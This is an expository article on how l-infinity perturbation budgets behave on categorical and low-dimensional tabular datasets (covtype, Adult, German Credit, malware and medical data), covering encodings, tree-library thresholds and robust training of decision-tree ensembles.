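# L-infinity perturbation budgets on categorical and low-dimensional data, and when robustness benchmarks should exclude such datasets

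## Background: perturbation budgets, feature encodings and robustness tests

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that changes too small to see could make an image classifier change its prediction. Robustness tests measure how well a model withstands such changes. They must limit what the attacker can change, because an attacker without limits could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, and the model would then be right to change its answer.

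Under the very common l-infinity budget, written ε (epsilon), an attacker may change every input feature at once, but none by more than ε. This limit became standard in work on image pixels. Researchers now also apply it to tables of loans, patients or census respondents, where one column holds income and another marital status. Whether it suits such data depends on the columns, how the experimenter encodes them as numbers, and the purpose of the test.

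### Budget, ball and robust accuracy

Let x be a record with numerical features, y its correct class and f the model. The perturbation ball is the set of all inputs within the budget:

Ball(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every feature j }

Despite its name, this ball is a box, with an interval of width 2ε for each feature. The l-infinity norm of a change δ, written ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change in any single feature. The minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest budget at which the model can go wrong on x:

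r*(x) = min ‖δ‖∞ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y

Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly at every point of their perturbation balls. In terms of r*, following Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, it is

robust accuracy(ε) = (number of test inputs with r* > ε) / (number of test inputs)

where r* is 0 for any input that the model already gets wrong.

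Suppose a lender's model uses two features, income and debt, both scaled from 0 to 1. It approves an application only if income is above 0.50 and debt is at most 0.25. It correctly refuses an applicant with income 0.42 and debt 0.30. To get approval, that applicant must raise income by just over 0.08 and lower debt by 0.05. The l-infinity norm counts only the larger change, so r* is 0.08; a norm that adds the changes would give 0.13. At ε = 0.05, the box runs from 0.37 to 0.47 in income and from 0.25 to 0.35 in debt, and the model refuses every point in it. At ε = 0.1, the box extends to an income of 0.52 and a debt of 0.20, and the model approves the points in that corner. Suppose three other test records have r* values of 0, 0.03 and 0.20. Robust accuracy is then 75% at ε = 0, 50% at ε = 0.05 and 25% at ε = 0.1.

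Robust accuracy is therefore a curve, and a test at one budget measures only one point on it. Two models' curves can cross, so their ranking can depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε on the ImageNet photo dataset, all ten models in their l-infinity ranking moved by at least two places. Yet *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) found that 12 of the 22 papers it examined from three leading conferences gave results for only one budget. It criticizes researchers for usually choosing the budget without concrete reasons.

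### Why the budget suited images

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies L-infinity budgets for images by the limited precision of pixel values. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should therefore not respond to a perturbation that changes every pixel by less than that. An L-infinity budget expresses this condition because it caps the largest change to any pixel. In the paper's best-known demonstration, a perturbation with a budget of 0.007, the size of the smallest bit, changed a network's classification of a photograph.

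They also explained why such a small perturbation could be enough. Suppose a linear model has n weights of average magnitude m, and the attacker shifts each feature by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The model's score then moves by ε·m·n. Invisible shifts to many thousands of pixels therefore add up to a large change in the score, which is hardly possible with only eight columns.

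Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built the public leaderboard that made 8/255 the standard L-infinity budget for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 4/255 the standard for ImageNet. They took these budgets from earlier researchers, who had chosen them so that no perturbation within the budget should change an image's true label.

Behind this practice stand three assumptions: comparable units, valid intermediate values and an unchanged true label. A table may break any of them.

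Pixel values are comparable because they all measure colour intensity on the same scale. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) point out in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that the dimensions of a table may instead include salary, age and marital status. In *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020) consider l-infinity distances compromised by such differences in scale and prefer to count how many features the attacker changes.

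Perturbations can also produce intermediate values that a feature cannot take. A pixel can take almost any brightness between black and white, but a number of children must be whole. Rounding makes the record valid again but may also cancel the attack, as when 2 is perturbed to 2.1 and rounds back to 2. Columns also constrain one another, since a year of death cannot precede a year of birth. A perturbed record is feasible if it could exist, with valid categories, ranges and relations between columns. Feasibility is separate from mutability, which is whether the attacker can change a given feature at all. For example, an attacker cannot change a patient's blood type, even to another valid value.

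A robustness test is meaningful only if the perturbations it allows leave the true label unchanged. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) state explicitly in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that small changes under the chosen measure should not change the true class, and so should not change the model's prediction either. They add that the right measure and budget depend on the task, and for binary features they suggest looking more closely at the number of changed features.

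Even images can violate this assumption. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, each pixel is close to either ink or no ink, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued from this that a classifier should tolerate changes of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered digits by up to 0.4 per pixel and asked people what they saw. When the researchers made the changes by hand, people saw a different digit in 88% of cases. One model was proven to be 87% accurate at that budget, yet it agreed with the human labels on only 12% of the handmade examples. The proof was sound, but the budget allowed changes that turned one digit into another.

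People can look at a perturbed image and judge whether its label still fits. The label in a loan table records whether a borrower repaid, and no panel of observers can say what would have happened at a slightly different income. Kireev and colleagues drop the requirement that changes be imperceptible. They ask whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is "imperceptible", and conclude that the question is badly posed, because a fraudster who gets a feasible transaction past the detector at acceptable cost has succeeded, however visible the change. This argument is convincing for fraud, where the attacker's intention largely determines whether a transaction is fraudulent, but less convincing for medical data, where a different measurement may simply mean a different patient.

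### The same ε after different scaling

Experimenters deal with incompatible units by rescaling the columns. Min-max scaling maps each column to the interval from 0 to 1:

x′ = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread:

x′ = (x − mean) / (standard deviation)

A budget of ε allows a value to change, in its original units, by up to ε times the column's range if the column was min-max scaled to [0, 1], or up to ε times its standard deviation if it was standardized.

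Two 2026 studies of loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender, show how much these can differ. Both use ε = 0.1, but *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses min-max scaling, while *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses standardisation. The conversions below use Niewzwaag and colleagues' statistics for about 396,000 loans.

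| Feature | Range | Standard deviation | Change allowed by ε = 0.1, min-max | Change allowed by ε = 0.1, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $500 to $40,000 | $8,357 | $3,950 | $836 |
| Interest rate | 5.32% to 30.99% | 4.47 points | 2.57 points | 0.45 points |
| Annual income | $0 to $8,706,582 | $61,638 | $870,658 | $6,164 |
| Open accounts | 0 to 90 | 5.13 | 9 | 0.51 |
| Public records | 0 to 86 | 0.53 | 8.6 | 0.05 |

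These figures illustrate the size of the gap but are not the exact steps in either experiment. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before scaling, which may have shortened some ranges, and Zeng and colleagues used a larger extract.

In the income row, a single extreme value makes the budget too large. Three-quarters of the borrowers earn $90,000 or less, but one income of $8.7 million sets the range, and a tenth of that range is enough to change almost any borrower's income into almost any other's. For open accounts, min-max scaling allows a change of up to nine accounts in either direction, but the standardised budget allows only about half an account, which is too small for any whole-number change.

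Rescaling puts the columns on a common numerical scale, but that scale is based on the spread of the data and doesn't reflect what an applicant could falsify or a clerk could mistype. A budget on scaled data can also be so large that it rules out no changes within the scaled range. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) scales numerical columns to between 0 and 1 and tests budgets up to ε = 1, at which the box around any record contains every other record in the scaled range.

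### Categories and trees

Most models need categories to be encoded as numbers. One-hot encoding stores a category as several 0/1 columns, exactly one of which is 1. With three possible values, the first is (1, 0, 0) and the second is (0, 1, 0). Switching between them changes two columns by 1 each, so the switch has an l-infinity size of 1, as does a switch between any other two categories. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) describes the same mismatch for Euclidean distance, where a category switch has a large, fixed size, while a much smaller numerical change may deceive the model just as well.

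Smaller budgets produce vectors such as (0.1, 0.9, 0), which don't represent any category. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) reject a perturbed block unless every value is 0 or 1 and exactly one column is active.

Ordinal encoding stores categories as the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, whether or not the categories have an order. Niewzwaag and colleagues use consecutive numbers for the lender's 35 loan sub-grades, which run from best to worst, and one-hot columns for loan purpose and home ownership. Numbering the loan purposes would have put some closer together than others based only on their place in a list.

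The model matters as well as the encoding. Gradient-boosted decision trees still perform well on tabular data, and Zeng and colleagues include them because they are a common choice in working fraud-detection systems. At each node, a decision tree compares one feature of a record with a fixed value, the split threshold, to choose the next branch. The leaf the record reaches gives the prediction. The lender's rule above is a small tree with thresholds at 0.50 and 0.25. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. A random forest trains them separately, while boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

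Changing the input does not affect the model's output if the input stays in the same leaf, so an attacker gains only by pushing a feature across a threshold. A feature is movable if it can cross at least one of the model's thresholds within the budget. For the refused applicant, debt is movable at ε = 0.06 but income is not, and both are movable at ε = 0.1.

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses an example with ten points and two features to show that a more accurate split can be less robust. A split on one feature classifies eight points correctly, but the threshold crosses every point's perturbation ball, so worst-case accuracy is zero. A split on the other feature classifies only seven points correctly, but all seven remain correct under any perturbation within the budget.

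### Attack and verification

The two ways to check whether a ball contains a misclassified point are attack and verification. An attack searches for such a point. If it finds one, the size of the perturbation is an upper bound on r*. If it finds none, the point may not exist or the search may have missed it. Verification tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget, and the largest budget for which the proof succeeds is a lower bound on r*.

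For the refused applicant, an attack might find the approved point with income 0.53 and debt 0.20, which shows that r* is at most 0.11. A verifier checks whole regions instead. The only approving leaf covers incomes above 0.50, and the box at ε = 0.07 stops at 0.49, so no point in the box is approved. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that such a check on a single tree takes time proportional to the tree's size. For an ensemble, the verifier must work out which leaves of different trees one input can reach together. This problem is NP-complete in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Some verifiers therefore use an approximation and may return "unknown".

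A weak attack makes robust accuracy look too high, while a loose proof makes it look too low. RobustBench reports only attack results. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs where the earlier ones failed.

Carlini and colleagues defend norm budgets as a useful minimum because a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. That inference can be wrong for tabular data, where every misclassified point in the ball may be a record that could not exist. A proof of robustness within the ball is more reliable, since it covers the feasible examples there along with the impossible ones. However, it does not cover feasible changes outside the ball, such as a switch of category when ε is below 1.

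For any dataset in a robustness benchmark, we need to ask whether the budget describes a change worth defending against and whether the dataset is suitable for what the experiment is meant to measure. A dataset can meet one requirement without the other. For example, a table of eight continuous measurements may have a sensible budget but too few features to demonstrate a speed gain that appears only with hundreds. A wide table of coded categories may be suitable for timing a verifier even if the budget does not correspond to any change someone could make.

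## Forest cover and census data: what a budget does to coded categories

Covertype, usually shortened to covtype, is a table whose columns mostly encode categories. Each of its 581,012 records describes a 30-by-30-metre square of the Roosevelt National Forest in northern Colorado, and the task is to predict which of seven kinds of tree cover grows there. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Covertype* (1998) lists 54 input columns. Ten hold measurements: elevation, slope, aspect (the compass direction the slope faces), three hillshade values, and four distances to water, roads and wildfire ignition points. The other 44 are 0/1 columns in two one-hot blocks, with four columns for the wilderness area and 40 for the soil type.

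Nobody gains by falsifying these records, so a budget can only represent errors in the maps and surveys behind them. An elevation may be off by a few metres, but an error in soil type replaces one type with another. An l-infinity budget applies the same ε to both kinds of column, with very different effects.

### Ten measurements and 44 switches

Elevation in covtype runs from 1,859 to 3,858 metres. After min-max scaling, a budget of 0.2 permits a change of about 400 metres, far more than a plausible surveying error. A change that large could also alter the true label, because the wilderness areas differ in both elevation and tree species. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, Cache la Poudre, the lowest area, tends to have ponderosa pine, Douglas fir and cottonwood, while Neota, probably the highest, has mainly spruce and fir. Aspect, the compass direction a slope faces, is circular,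 so slopes facing 359° and 1° differ by only two degrees, but scaling puts them at opposite ends of the column's range.

Suppose a tree tests whether a soil-type column, stored as 0 or 1, is above 0.5. Within a budget of ε, a 0 can rise no higher than ε and a 1 can fall no lower than 1 − ε. If ε is below 0.5, neither value can cross the threshold, so the record follows the same branch as before. If ε is above 0.5, both can cross. All 44 of the 0/1 columns have the same threshold, so their values all become able to cross it at the same budget.

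A small invented tree shows the effect on robust accuracy. It predicts ponderosa pine if the Cache la Poudre column is above 0.5. Otherwise it predicts spruce/fir if scaled elevation is above 0.6, and lodgepole pine if not. It classifies these five squares correctly:

| Square | Cache la Poudre column | Scaled elevation | Prediction | Smallest change that alters the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
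| A | 0 | 0.50 | Lodgepole pine | Just over 0.10, in elevation |
| B | 0 | 0.90 | Spruce/fir | 0.30, in elevation |
| C | 0 | 0.08 | Lodgepole pine | Just over 0.50, in the area column |
| D | 1 | 0.20 | Ponderosa pine | 0.50, in the area column |
| E | 1 | 0.30 | Ponderosa pine | 0.50, in the area column |

Robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0.2, 60% at both ε = 0.4 and ε = 0.49, and zero at ε = 0.51. The sudden drop after 0.49 comes from the area column, because every square lies at the same distance from that column's threshold. Elevation alone would give a gradual decline, since squares lie at many different distances from the elevation threshold.

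Once the budget exceeds 0.5, almost every combination of categories in the ball is impossible. A perturbation can put each of the 44 binary columns on either side of the threshold, which gives 2⁴⁴, or about 17.6 trillion, combinations. Only 4 × 40 = 160 of them have exactly one wilderness area and one soil type. A tree with thresholds at 0.5 also gives the same answer for 0.49 and 0.51 as for 0 and 1, so an attacker can get the full effect of switching a column by moving its value just over half the distance.

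The budget an attacker needs to change a category depends on how the data are scaled. If the experimenter standardises a 0/1 column in which a share p of the records have a 1, the two values end up 1/√(p(1 − p)) apart, and the midpoint is half that distance from each. To reach the midpoint, the attacker needs a budget of 1 for a category that covers half the records, and about 5 for a soil type found in 1% of them. Standardisation therefore replaces the single threshold with one that varies by category, and rare categories become the hardest to add or remove purely because of the scaling.

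### Robust training with a budget of 0.2

Chen and colleagues fitted two ensembles of 80 boosted trees to 400,000 covtype records, one in the ordinary way and one with their own robust training method at ε = 0.2. Their method changes how a tree chooses its splits. For each candidate threshold, it collects the "ambiguity set", the records whose values lie within ε of the threshold, because a perturbation could push them to either side. It then scores the split in four ways and uses the lowest score: with the ambiguous records where they are, with all of them on the left, with all of them on the right, and with each moved to the opposite side.

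Candidate thresholds lie halfway between neighbouring values, so the threshold on a 0/1 column is 0.5. At ε = 0.2, the ambiguity set covers values from 0.3 to 0.7. No record has such a value, so the four scores are identical and a split on soil type keeps its ordinary score. But a split on elevation has an ambiguous band 800 metres wide.

Suppose the elevation split scores 10 on the original data but only 4 in the worst case, while a soil split scores 6 in both. Ordinary training chooses elevation and robust training chooses soil. If ε rises to 0.6, the ambiguity set of the soil split contains every record, and in the worst case they all fall on one side, so the split separates nothing. Robust training would then gain nothing from using soil type. Whether the method favours or avoids the categories therefore depends on whether the experimenter sets the budget below or above 0.5, not on how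 reliable the soil maps are.

The robust model classified 84.7% of test records correctly, compared with 87.7% for the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues then attacked records each model had classified correctly, using a method that queries the model to search for the direction in which a wrong answer is nearest. The attack succeeded on every record, with an average perturbation of 0.081 for the robust model and 0.061 for the ordinary one. Robust training increased the average perturbation by a factor of 1.31, compared with 5.18 on the MNIST digits.

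These averages are upper bounds on the minimal adversarial perturbation, and may be loose. On a smaller dataset, cod-rna, an exact method gave an average of 0.034 for the ordinary model, while the search gave 0.053. The exact method handles only two classes, so it can't be used on covtype.

The averages also show which columns the attacks used. A perturbation smaller than 0.5 cannot push a 0/1 column past a threshold at 0.5. The attacks on the robust model had an average size of 0.081, so at most 16.2% of them can have had a size of 0.5 or more. At least 83% therefore succeeded through the ten measurements, without changing a branch at any wilderness or soil column. The same calculation gives at least 87% for the ordinary model, and it also limits the robust model's accuracy at the training budget of 0.2. At most 40.5% of the attacked records can have required a larger perturbation than that,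 so the accuracy was at most about 34%.

For most records, then, the experiment measures robustness to changes in terrain. An average perturbation of 0.081 corresponds to about 160 metres of elevation. The attacker could gain almost nothing by changing the 44 category columns. Researchers also use covtype to measure how fast verifiers run, but at budgets below 0.5 its effective width is ten columns rather than 54.

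Chen and colleagues mention giving each feature its own budget, which would make the assumption visible. An evaluator could set the soil budget to 0 and state that soil type cannot change, or set it to 1 and allow any change. A single ε of 0.2 for all features also prevents soil type from changing, but it doesn't require the evaluator to defend that choice.

### Where the software puts the threshold

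All of this assumes that trees split a 0/1 column at 0.5, but not all tree libraries do. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, a tree splits at the midpoint between neighbouring values, which is 0.5 for such a column. XGBoost, the boosting library that Chen and colleagues modified, also uses midpoints in its "exact" training method. Code quoted in *Case distinction*, a thread on the XGBoost forum, adds two neighbouring values and multiplies the sum by 0.5. But exact training is slow on large data and, according to XGBoost's *Tree Methods*, is often replaced by approximate methods that group values into histogram bins.

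The histogram method places its thresholds on data values. In the 2021 version of XGBoost's *quantile.cc*, the binning code skips the smallest value in a column, records the rest as cut points and adds a final cut above the largest. A column of zeros and ones gets cuts at 1 and 2.00001. XGBoost then assigns each value to the first bin whose cut point is strictly greater than the value, so 0 goes in the bin that ends at 1, and 1 goes in the one that ends at 2.00001. The split between them tests whether the value is below 1.

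On valid data, this split is identical to one at 0.5, but under perturbation an arbitrarily small budget can send a stored 1 down the branch for 0. The impossible value 0.99, for example, takes that branch because it is below 1. A stored 0, however, must rise to 1 before it takes the other branch. In covtype, where each record has one active area and one active soil type, any budget above zero would let the attacker delete both, leaving a record with no area or soil type. The attacker could not add a replacement until ε = 1.

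When XGBoost trains on a sparse matrix, a format that leaves out the zeros, it can set a threshold below both values of a 0/1 column. In *xgboost plot tree binary feature interpretation*, a question on the programming forum Stack Overflow, a user who had trained on such a matrix asked about thresholds of −0.00000095 on 0/1 columns. Neither 0 nor 1 is below that number, so the split separates records that have an entry from those that have none, which XGBoost treats as missing. If an attack program then writes out the zeros as ordinary numbers, they take the same branch as the ones, and the model's predictions may change before the attack begins.

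The table gives the smallest change that sends a record down the wrong branch in each case.

| Software and method | Threshold | To move a stored 1 | To move a stored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 0.5 | 0.5 | Just over 0.5 |
| XGBoost, exact | 0.5 | Just over 0.5 | 0.5 |
| XGBoost, histogram | 1 | Any decrease | 1 |
| XGBoost, zeros left out | Just below 0 | Just over 1 | No distance: the entry is missing |

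Two models can therefore make the same predictions on every valid record and still have quite different robust accuracy, because one library sets the threshold at 0.5 and the other at 1. Evaluators can remove this difference by moving each threshold on a 0/1 column to 0.5 after training, which leaves every prediction on valid data unchanged. They should at least check the thresholds before comparing models from different libraries.

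XGBoost can also split on categories without using numerical thresholds. Since version 1.5, according to XGBoost's *Categorical Data*, a split can test whether a value equals a given category or belongs to a set of categories. Neither test involves a distance, so an l-infinity budget has no natural meaning for it. XGBoost 3.3.0 no longer needs a special setting to accept tables with categorical columns. Scikit-learn's trees still do not support categorical variables, according to its user guide *Decision Trees*, so users must first convert the categories to numbers.

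### Census and credit data: categories on a line

Ordinal encoding, unlike one-hot encoding, places some categories farther apart than others. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, used ordinal encoding for all the categorical columns in a study of six datasets. Two of the datasets, Adult and German Credit, are standard tests for tabular models. Adult contains US census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants.

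The study is mainly about computing time. It follows a model through three stages, in which the researchers choose a budget, train the model and verify it with an exact solver. They object that earlier experimenters chose budgets arbitrarily, and they replace this choice with a search. It begins with an ordinary random forest and a trial value of ε. The solver finds the share of test records on which an attack exists, and the researchers calculate

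success rate(ε) = 1 − (robust accuracy at ε) / (ordinary accuracy)

They then adjust ε and repeat until the success rate is about 10%. The resulting budgets are 0.06 for German Credit, 0.05 for the Wine dataset, 0.04 for Ionosphere (radar signals), 0.007 for Microsoft malware data, 0.0033 for Adult and 0.00015 for a set of card transactions.

This procedure is reproducible, unlike most ways of choosing a budget. But it fits the budget to the weakness of one model, and the result may not correspond to any change in a person or a loan. The fit doesn't carry over well even to other random forests. When Gerlach and colleagues retuned the forests for both accuracy and robustness, the Adult forest's accuracy at the chosen budget fell from 85% to 84%, while the card transaction forest's fell from 77% to 10%. The target in both cases was a loss of about a tenth.

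Adult's budget is too small to change most of its columns to another value. On columns scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.0033 allows a change of about a quarter of a year in age and a third of an hour in weekly working time. Both columns hold whole numbers, so these changes are too small to cross a threshold midway between two values. No categorical column can change category either. The budget allows meaningful changes only in capital gains (up to $330), capital losses (up to $14) and, if the model includes it, the census weight, which estimates how many people the record represents. High robust accuracy on Adult at this budget therefore indicates that small changes in investment income rarely alter the prediction, but it doesn't measure robustness to changes in occupation, marital status or education. That helps explain why the plain forest, at 84%, did about as well as the specially trained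 models, at 84% or 85%.

With larger budgets, categories begin to move, but at different rates. Ordinal encoding of K categories, scaled to run from 0 to 1, puts neighbours 1/(K − 1) apart. The number of valid steps that a budget allows in each direction is

valid steps = ε(K − 1), rounded down

A tree responds earlier, because its thresholds lie halfway between categories. The number it can cross is

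thresholds crossed = ε(K − 1) + ½, rounded down

except when a value lands exactly on a threshold. For five Adult columns at ε = 0.1, this gives:

| Column | Categories | Distance between neighbours | Valid steps | Thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Marital status | 7 | 0.167 | 0 | 1 |
| Occupation | 14 | 0.077 | 1 | 1 |
| Native country | 41 | 0.025 | 4 | 4 |

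For marital status, the budget is too small to reach another valid status but large enough to cross a threshold between two of them. An attack can therefore change the branch only by using a value that lies between the codes for two statuses.

How easily an attack can change a column depends on the number of categories. If an analyst merges the 41 countries into "United States" and "elsewhere", an attack can no longer change the country column, which was easy to change before. Robust accuracy may then rise even though misreporting a person's country is no harder.

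The order of the categories also matters. In alphabetical order, the United States is 39th of the 41 countries. At ε = 0.1, a perturbation can change a person's birthplace from the United States to Taiwan, Thailand, Vietnam or Yugoslavia, but not to Canada or Mexico. Order also matters in German Credit, where the budget is 0.06. Loan purpose, with ten values in use, is the only categorical column the budget can change, because its nearest threshold is 0.056 away. The purposes are labeled A40 through A410, so an encoder that sorts the labels as text puts A410 ("other") between A41 (used cars) and A42 (furniture).

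Gerlach and colleagues acknowledge that this encoding "loses equal distance representation", but add that the loss mainly affects columns with more than three values and that these are rare. The loss already occurs with three values, which are coded as 0, 0.5 and 1, so the outer two are twice as far from each other as from the middle one. Columns with more than three values are also common in Adult, where seven of the eight categorical columns have at least five.

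Their timing results depend less on what the budget means. Robust random forests trained quickly but took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. Boosted ensembles were generally easier to verify than forests, and verification time grew steeply with tree depth and the number of trees. These measurements remain useful for choosing a training method. The encoding still matters a little, because a verifier can decide in advance the outcome of every node that tests a column the budget can't change. A dataset with many such columns is therefore easier to verify than you would expect from its total number of columns.

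### Renumbering the categories as a test

An evaluator can measure how much the order of the categories affects the result by renumbering them at random and repeating the test. For example, suppose a model predicts high income for managers and professionals and low income for three other occupations. Each occupation contains one correctly classified person, the budget is 0.3, and the thresholds lie halfway between codes.

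| Occupation | Prediction | Code in the first numbering | Code in the second numbering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Low | 0 | 0.25 |
| Clerical | Low | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Farming | Low | 0.50 | 1 |
| Managerial | High | 0.75 | 0 |
| Professional | High | 1 | 0.50 |

In the first numbering, the only relevant threshold is at 0.625, between farming and managerial work. A perturbation within the budget can move the people in those two occupations across it but not the other three, so robust accuracy is 60%. In the second numbering, high and low predictions alternate, and a perturbation can produce a wrong prediction for everyone except the farmer, so robust accuracy is 20%. The people, their occupations and the model's predictions for every valid record are identical in both cases, so the 40-point difference comes entirely from the numbering.

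On a real dataset, an evaluator would randomly renumber the categories in the unordered columns perhaps 20 times, retrain the model on each version and measure robust accuracy at the same ε. Categories with a real order, such as levels of education, should keep their order. Retraining alone causes some variation, so the evaluator needs a control group of models trained on the original numbering with different random seeds. If robust accuracy varies more between numberings than between seeds, part of the score depends on the coding.

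Retraining after the categories are renumbered changes both the trees and the perturbation ball. To measure the effect of the numbering alone, the evaluator can keep one model fixed, with splits that test for sets of categories, and let an attacker switch to any category whose code is within ε of the original under the current numbering. Any change in robust accuracy must then come from the codes.

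A stable score does not prove that the budget makes sense, because this test can detect only arbitrary distances between categories. Adult with a budget of 0.0033 would pass because no category can change under any numbering. One-hot columns would pass too, since reordering them leaves the distances unchanged. Evaluators should first count the categorical columns in which the budget allows a category to change.

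### Malware data: robustness through reliance on categories

If perturbations within a small budget cannot change categories, a model that relies on those categories will have higher robust accuracy. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* while designing ensembles that a verifier could check quickly and exactly. They achieved this by requiring any two trees that test the same feature to use thresholds more than 2ε apart.

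Under this rule, a feature cannot cross thresholds in two different trees, because the budget only lets it vary over an interval of width 2ε. Attacks on different trees therefore use different features and can always be combined. Without the rule, they can conflict. For example, with a budget of 2 and a feature value of 11, the attacker may need to go below 10 to fool one tree and above 12 to fool another. The rule lets a verifier check a majority vote against an l-infinity attacker by counting the trees that the attacker can fool individually, since a single perturbation can fool all of them. This takes time roughly proportional to the size of the ensemble, whereas the general problem is NP-complete.

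Calzavara and colleagues call these models large-spread ensembles. To build one, they train an ordinary random forest, select trees whose thresholds conflict as little as possible, and shift the thresholds that are still too close. They tested the method on four datasets, including REWEMA, a malware-detection set with 6,271 records and 630 features.

On REWEMA, an ordinary forest of 101 trees had an accuracy of 98% and a robust accuracy of 78% at a budget of 0.015. The large-spread ensemble's accuracy and robust accuracy at that budget were both 88%, to the nearest percentage point. At the smallest budget, 0.005, the trade-off was much less favorable, because using the ensemble raised robust accuracy from 88% to 89% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 98% to 89%.

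To explain the results, the researchers measured how much each model relied on each feature. The ordinary forest depended heavily on a few numerical features, while the large-spread ensemble gave more weight to categorical and ordinal ones. They conclude that categorical features, and others with widely scattered values, are harder for a norm-bounded attacker to exploit because crossing a threshold takes a larger perturbation. On Webspam, a spam-detection dataset, both models gave more weight to numerical features, but the large-spread ensemble relied more on those with scattered values than on those concentrated near zero.

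A comparison of attackers supports this explanation. An attacker limited by the sum of the changes must divide the budget among the features, while an l-infinity attacker can spend the full budget on each. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.015, the smaller large-spread ensemble was 83% robust against the l-infinity attacker and 93% robust against the sum-limited attacker. On REWEMA, the larger ensemble was 88% robust against both. Being able to change all 630 features at once did not help the l-infinity attacker there, presumably because the important thresholds were out of reach.

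The spacing rule may also favour coded columns. Moving a threshold on a numerical feature with closely spaced values sends some training records down a different branch, which can reduce accuracy. On a 0/1 column, a threshold can move from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 without changing any valid record's branch. With a budget of 0.015, about 30 trees can split on such a column while keeping their thresholds far enough apart.

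This protection is real for small numerical noise. If a few numerical measurements of a program fluctuate slightly, a model that relies mainly on the program's categorical features will give the same answer, and the verifier proves it. The same is true of a forest model that depends on soil type when the recorded elevation is wrong by a few metres.

A malware author is not limited to small noise, though. Rebuilding a program may change one of its categorical properties, and a budget of 0.015 excludes that change. Heavy reliance on categories could therefore make a model easier for this attacker to evade even as its robust accuracy rises. The REWEMA results cannot rule this out, because all the attackers in the experiment are norm-bounded.

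Which account is right depends on whether the attacker can change the category. If not, it is reasonable for a model to rely on it, and the evaluator can give that column a budget of zero and explain why. If so, the L-infinity score leaves out what may be the easiest attack.

Testing decision trees directly against that attack often takes little computation. A covtype record has 159 alternative combinations of wilderness area and soil type, so an evaluator can keep the measurements fixed and run 159 predictions to see whether any combination changes the predicted class. Repeating this for 5,000 records takes 795,000 predictions, which is a small job for a model with 80 trees, and the evaluator can skip combinations that never occur in the surveyed forest.

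## Diabetes and breast cancer data: few features and large steps

The diabetes and breast-cancer datasets contain measurements, counts and grades, all of which are ordered, so moving a value up or down has a meaning. But the datasets have only eight and ten features, respectively, and Chen and colleagues trained robust trees on them with budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, after scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1. Those budgets are six to ten times the usual 8/255 for small photographs. If a model does badly under them, the cause could be the small number of features or the size of the budget.

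The diabetes table describes 768 women of Pima heritage, and the task is to predict which of them developed diabetes. The breast-cancer table describes 683 samples of breast cells, each benign or malignant. In both, about 65% of the records belong to the larger class (500 women without diabetes and 444 benign samples). A model that ignores its input and always predicts the larger class therefore has a robust accuracy of about 65% at every budget, because no perturbation can change its answer. A model with lower robust accuracy does worse than this baseline.

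### Accuracy and minimal perturbation

On each dataset, Chen and colleagues trained a single tree and a boosted ensemble, first in the ordinary way and then with their robust method. For each model, they attacked up to 100 test records that it had classified correctly. The models were small enough to attack exactly, by writing the trees as a mixed-integer linear program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) and solving for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

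| Dataset and model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Average minimal perturbation, ordinary | Average minimal perturbation, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer, single tree | 94.2% | 94.8% | 0.173 | 0.463 |
| Breast-cancer, 4 boosted trees | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| Diabetes, single tree | 74.7% | 68.8% | 0.060 | 0.203 |
| Diabetes, 20 boosted trees | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |

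Robust training at least doubled the average minimal perturbation in all four cases. The differences in accuracy are mostly tiny. The test sets hold 137 and 154 records, and each robust ensemble classified just two more patients correctly. The exception is the single diabetes tree, which classified nine fewer patients correctly and ended less than four percentage points above the constant model in accuracy. Its average minimal perturbation more than tripled, but this average can rise simply because a model has become more like a constant one, whose predictions no perturbation can change.

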